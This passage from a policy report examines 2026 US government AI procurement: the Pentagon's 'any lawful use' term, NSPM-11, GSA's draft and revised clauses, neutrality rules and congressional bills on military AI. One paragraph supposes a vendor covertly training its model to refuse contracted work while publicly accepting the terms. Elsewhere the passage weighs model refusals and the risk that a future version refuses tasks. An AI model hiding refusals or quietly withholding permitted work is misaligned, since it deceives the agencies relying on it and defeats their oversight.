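On balance, competition explains more of this behaviour than fear does. Google, the only one of the three that clearly signed after the exclusion, had dropped its weapons pledge a year earlier. OpenAI kept negotiating after it signed, which a frightened company would have been less likely to do, and obtained an extra sentence about surveillance within days. Amazon and Google had also reportedly accepted similar terms from Israel in 2021, when no supplier had been punished in this way, so companies do give up restrictions for a contract alone.

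The timing does not completely rule out fear of exclusion as a motive. The Pentagon's January memo had already made clear that it would insist on its terms, and the press was covering the dispute with Anthropic by then. A rival could have guessed, before Hegseth said so, that refusing would bring more than a lost sale. Even low odds of exclusion would have been reason to worry, since losing a small percentage of other business can outweigh a $200 million contract. Internal records from the negotiations would be the best evidence. Fear played some part if executives discussed the designation when they decided to accept the term, but probably not if they discussed only revenue and competitors.

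The June export-control order may also explain a vendor's caution since then. Fortune (2026) quoted David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, who predicted that the order would have a "chilling effect" on research. He thought OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue to a similar order. He also expected the dispute to end within 48 hours, but the models were unavailable for almost three weeks. According to Lawfare, OpenAI did initially limit the release of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request, so it is hard to tell whether the company was afraid or simply cooperating. The June order concerned the release of powerful models, not military usage restrictions, so a company that now consults Washington before a launch is not necessarily responding to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

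It is even harder to tell whether vendors have started hiding their limits. The Pentagon held Anthropic's public statements against it, so another developer with the same objections could conclude that it should sign the "any lawful use" term, say nothing, and train its model to refuse the work. There is no evidence that any company has done this, and a vendor that tried it would risk a far more serious accusation of sabotage if the Pentagon found out. But the exclusion has made it riskier for vendors to be open about their limits. If a vendor did hide them, the Pentagon would have to discover through testing the kind of limit that Anthropic disclosed in advance.

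## Setting the terms for every vendor: contract clauses and legislation

The Pentagon adopted a general rule on usage restrictions seven weeks before it singled out Anthropic. A buyer that writes the same terms into every contract does not have to decide whether each vendor is trustworthy, and a vendor that dislikes the terms can decline to sell without a penalty. During 2026 the administration tried to set such terms for military and civilian agencies. Members of Congress proposed laws that would limit some of the same uses regardless of what a contract allowed.

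### From the Pentagon's memo to a presidential order

Hegseth's January memo rejected vendors' limits on lawful military uses of AI and made "any lawful use" the standard contract term. Defense One (2026) explained that a military use of AI would then have to meet only the legal standard that governs force in general, not a stricter one written for AI. The memo's 180-day deadline for the new wording fell on 8 July. It is unclear whether the Pentagon had a single standard clause by then, but the eight companies that signed agreements in May had accepted a similar term, "lawful operational use".

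OpenAI's safeguards show that the Pentagon still negotiated over this supposedly uniform term. The Hacker News reported that OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to extend the same terms to all AI companies. Such a uniform contract would have contained limits as well as permissions, and no vendor could have won business by dropping the limits.

President Trump extended the policy beyond the Pentagon on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers the intelligence agencies and every other body with a national security role. These agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly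 shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy, including contracts on which such a company is only a subcontractor. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to the White House.

*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, interprets this as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. That may well be the purpose, but the memorandum does not mention usage policies. Its test is whether a company can stop the system. Anthropic's two limits did not enable it to do so once the Pentagon had deployed a model. OpenAI's classifiers fit the description better. The Pentagon could resolve this by approving the classifiers in advance, although the memorandum's wording is ambiguous about whether approval excuses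 blocking or only modification.

Ending a contract is much milder than excluding the vendor. The government does not have to find that the company is a security risk, and the company's commercial customers have no reason to leave. The memorandum allows termination "for convenience", when the government no longer wants the work, and "for default", when it holds that the vendor failed to perform. A termination for default can count against the company when it bids again.

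### The proposed clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA) published a draft civilian counterpart on 6 March, a week after Trump's order against Anthropic. It intended the clause for the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts through which agencies buy commercial products. Under the draft, a vendor would give agencies an "irrevocable", royalty-free licence to use its AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" until the contract ended. The licence would also let the government's contractors use the system and let agencies integrate it with their own systems. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* connected the licence to the Anthropic dispute.

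The word "irrevocable" meant that a vendor could not have withdrawn its permission halfway through a contract, even if it believed the agency was misusing the model, and could only have declined to renew. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring noted in *AI for Government* (2026) that the clause would override any other contract terms about AI, including the seller's commercial licence. It would therefore have overridden any conflicting terms in a usage policy that an agency had accepted with an ordinary subscription.

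Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026) expressed "grave concerns" about the licence, conceding only that an "any lawful use" standard "may sound reasonable". Companies that sell to the government also worried about the clause's scope. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Terms for AI* (2026) proposed exempting AI that is built into common office tools or merely assists with a job, so that the clause would apply only where AI produces the work or makes decisions. The coalition also considered the ban on foreign components too broad. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* reported that the agency postponed the clause after industry asked for more time.

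On 17 June, GSA released a revised clause that dropped the "any lawful Government purpose" licence. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compares the two versions.

| | Draft of 6 March | Revision of 17 June |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | "AI capabilities", undefined | Language models that process government data, with exceptions for common products and incidental use |
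| What the government may do | Anything lawful | Only what the particular contract or order describes |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Vendors must "maximize" use of US-controlled models |
| Breach of the neutrality rules | Vendor may owe the cost of removing the system | Vendor owes it only after written notice and a failure to fix the problem |

Under the revision, an agency that buys a model to summarise benefit claims has no licence to track people with it. The agency's own description of the work sets this limit, so the vendor does not need a usage policy to impose it. But the agency could describe the work broadly, and an order for "analytical support to investigations" could restore much of what GSA had removed. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) advised AI providers to watch the breadth of each contract and order if they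 have concerns about how agencies use their systems.

The clause was still a proposal when the second comment period closed on 3 August. GSA's process had already let vendors object to the terms before losing any business, a chance Anthropic did not get. The January memo and the June memorandum took effect without public comment.

### A separate rule on political neutrality

Another set of contract terms concerns the content of a model's answers. On 20 October John Tenaglia, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, sent acquisition officials guidance on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". According to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), the guidance carries out an executive order Trump issued in July 2025. That order requires language models bought by federal agencies to answer factual questions truthfully, acknowledge uncertainty, and not manipulate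 their responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

Compliance with these principles is mandatory, but officials can adapt the wording of Tenaglia's templates to the risk of each purchase. The templates cover choosing what a vendor must disclose, inviting bids and writing the contract. The guidance also allows for the possibility that a reseller knows less about a model than its developer does.

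An "any lawful use" term governs what the customer may do with a model, while the neutrality rules govern how the developer shapes its answers. A vendor could satisfy either one and breach the other, for example by offering a model that answers every historical question accurately but forbidding its use in weapons, or by permitting every lawful use of a model that gives politically slanted answers.

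The two conditions overlap when a model refuses a task because of its training. If Claude declined to build a profile of a protester, Anthropic would call that a safeguard against surveillance, while an official might call it an ideological judgement. Hegseth's January memo placed both conditions in the same paragraph and ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days. R Street Institute's *Tech leader* asks what objectivity would mean when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends targets. A tester can't check a model's judgement of which target matters most against a record, as they could a date or a casualty figure.

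The 2025 order lets developers encode value judgements in a model if the user prompts them or if they are "readily accessible to the end user". A developer that publishes its model's values, as Anthropic does, has a better claim to this exception than one that hides them. The neutrality rules therefore give vendors a reason to be open about limits, though Anthropic's exclusion made doing so riskier.

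### How a uniform clause changes the market

Once every bidder has accepted the same clause, the buyer no longer has to switch suppliers to escape a restriction and can choose on price, quality and security. Vendors can no longer compete by offering different limits. An agency might prefer a model with a firm ban on surveillance, perhaps to reassure the public, but it cannot favor a vendor for offering one if the clause cancels the ban.

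The cost of refusing grows with each agency that adopts the clause. Suppose the illustrative vendor, with its $200 million Pentagon contract and $20 billion of other revenue, earns $300 million of that other revenue from civilian agencies. If only the Pentagon insists on the term, refusing costs the vendor $200 million. If all its federal customers do, refusing costs $500 million. That is still less than half of the $1.2 billion it would lose in the earlier example, where exclusion also drove away 5% of its other business. A common clause puts more pressure on vendors than one buyer's decision to switch, but less than exclusion, because it doesn't affect their private customers.

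GSA's revised clause passes obligations down to each company that develops, hosts or adapts a model or delivers the finished product. If the developer will not accept its share, a small firm that built its product on that model may also lose its federal sales.

Supporters of a uniform clause can point out that it treats vendors equally and lets them know the terms in advance. It also leaves decisions about lawful force to a government that voters can remove. Executives might set sensible limits today, but their successors might forbid something that most voters want the armed forces to do. A commentary in Lawfare argued that the Pentagon is free to find another contractor and a company is free to refuse, but "Neither side gets to conscript the other." A general condition of purchase fits this principle much better than exclusion does.

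The argument from democracy is weaker when the executive branch sets the terms alone. Congress did not vote on the January memo or the GSA draft. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) found it unclear how "regulation-by-contract" fitted with the administration's promise of an industry-friendly AI policy. In Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026), Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, called vendors' limits a "reasonable thing to expect from any contractor".

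A uniform clause may also exclude bidders the government could have used without any conflict. Anthropic's two limits don't affect translating manuals or scheduling aircraft maintenance, yet a blanket "any lawful use" term rules Claude out of that work too. GSA's June wording avoids this problem because the agency and the vendor have to agree only on the uses the agency is buying.

The strongest objection is that "lawful" is only as strict as current law. The Lawfare commentary noted that Congress wrote existing surveillance law long before AI could monitor millions of people at once. Some of the relevant rules are not statutes. OpenAI's contract cites Executive Order 12333, which governs intelligence gathering and which a president can rewrite. The Hacker News quoted the technology writer Mike Masnick calling it "one of the largest loopholes for surveilling Americans' communications". The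 June memorandum also gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The executive branch, which buys the models, therefore decides part of what counts as permitted use.

### Putting the limits into law

Legislation could meet this objection without giving vendors any say over operations. If Congress banned a use, every "any lawful use" contract would immediately exclude it without renegotiation, and the least scrupulous supplier would gain no advantage.

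Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, tried instead to protect vendors with an amendment to the Defense Production Act that would have forbidden agencies to retaliate against vendors of high-risk technologies. His office announced it on 2 March in *Silicon Valley Legislator Previews Congressional Action in Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute* (2026). The amendment failed in committee, according to Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*. One member objected that the House had not yet worked out its approach to AI and should not "jam it into this amendment". Under the amendment, an agency could still have switched suppliers, but it could not have blacklisted a vendor solely for refusing its demands.

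Other Democrats focused on the uses themselves. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the most detailed proposal on 2 June. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) would require an official no lower than an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs to approve high-risk uses in writing, including autonomous weapons, support for lethal targeting and some analysis of people inside the United States. The Pentagon would first have to test the system realistically, complete a legal review and prepare fallback procedures. It would normally have to notify Congress 15 days before deployment, but in extraordinary circumstances could do so up to 48 hours afterwards.

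On 8 June, Sen. Adam Schiff's office (2026) announced his bill, which would make a designated commander responsible for each use of force involving an autonomous weapon. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced a broader bill the same day, and theirs advanced furthest. The Senate Armed Services Committee, with the Republican majority's agreement, used much of it in its draft of the defence authorisation act, which Congress must pass every year. Senator Elissa Slotkin had expected the draft to include her March bill, and said in NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* that its inclusion would show bipartisan agreement.

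| Measure | Main effect | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Liccardo amendment | No retaliation against vendors that refuse terms | Failed in a House committee in March |
| Gillibrand bill | Senior approval and notice to Congress for high-risk uses | Referred to committee on 2 June |
| Schiff bill | A named commander, reviews and testing for autonomous weapons | Introduced in June |
| Coons–Reed bill | Human judgement and control over autonomous weapons | Largely absorbed into the Senate committee's defence bill |
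| Kelly–Subramanyam bill | Limits on military AI | Substantial portions absorbed into the same bill |
| House defence bill | Pentagon must update its own policy within a year | Passed the House on 22 July |
| Senate committee's defence bill | Detailed statutory rules on autonomous weapons | Reported by the committee on 16 June |

The Senate committee's text would permit lethal autonomous weapons under conditions detailed in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system must keep records of how it selected targets. The text would also write the Pentagon's existing review process into law and forbid AI from deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon. It would assign testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

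These rules would not replace Anthropic's two limits. A weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself could still be lawful if it passed the required tests and a commander could stop it. Liang found the committee's text on domestic surveillance less specific than the other Democratic proposals. Anthropic had objected to surveillance that existing law allows, so a general instruction to obey the law would still permit it. Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI* reported that arms control experts welcomed two of the Senate bills but feared that exceptions in the bills would weaken them.

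The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) noted in *The NDAA* that it still requires procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises and ends a use of force. They also noted that the Senate version does not directly address the Pentagon's power to waive its own review process in an urgent military need. Under the defence act for 2026, the Pentagon must already tell Congress within 30 days when it grants such a waiver, and an earlier act requires a briefing whenever the Pentagon changes the directive. Congress therefore learns of a looser policy but cannot block it without passing a new law.

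On 8 December, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated defence bill based on the committee's draft and the House bill. Their announcement gives no details of the AI provisions.

### Models that are easier to replace

Contract terms can also reduce a buyer's dependence on any one vendor, whatever restrictions that vendor imposes. The June memorandum gave agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to revise their procurement so that they could quickly bring in advanced models from several suppliers. It attributed "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" to previous administrations. The January strategy had called for open system architecture, which GovWin IQ's *A Wartime Approach to AI* predicted would weaken the hold of large prime contractors. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the summer's congressional defence bills also included provisions to promote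 competition in AI procurement.

A model is replaceable only if the software around it does not depend on its particular behavior. Engineers can put a common interface between the application and the model, and store each model's prompts separately. They also need a set of realistic tasks with known good answers. When a second model becomes available, they adjust its prompts, run the same tasks and correct what fails. Sending a small share of real work to the second model keeps it ready, but requires paying for both.

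Common tests would speed up such comparisons, but they are arriving slowly. The 2026 defence act requires a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models by June 2027, and assessments of its major systems by January 2028. Developers will release many new frontier models before those deadlines. The June memorandum set a much shorter deadline of 120 days for standard test methods across the national security agencies.

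Version control addresses the D.C. Circuit's worry that a future Claude might refuse tasks the current version performs. GSA's revised clause would require vendors to give at least 30 days' notice of planned material changes. An agency could use that time to run its test tasks on the new version and check for new refusals. If the tests reveal a problem, though, 30 days is far too short to replace the supplier.

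A rollback right would give the agency more time by requiring the vendor to keep the previous version available, so the agency could return to it if the new one failed. This is simple when a copy of the old model is already on the government's own network. If the vendor hosts the model, as OpenAI does, the contract would have to require the vendor to keep running the old version. Twelve months of guaranteed access would have covered the seven-month move away from Claude.

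An old version may contain security flaws that the vendor has fixed in the new one, and it would soon become one of the models that Judge Katsas described as "trapped in amber". But the military would need it only until another supplier was ready, and the better an agency has prepared its systems for a second model, the shorter that period will be.
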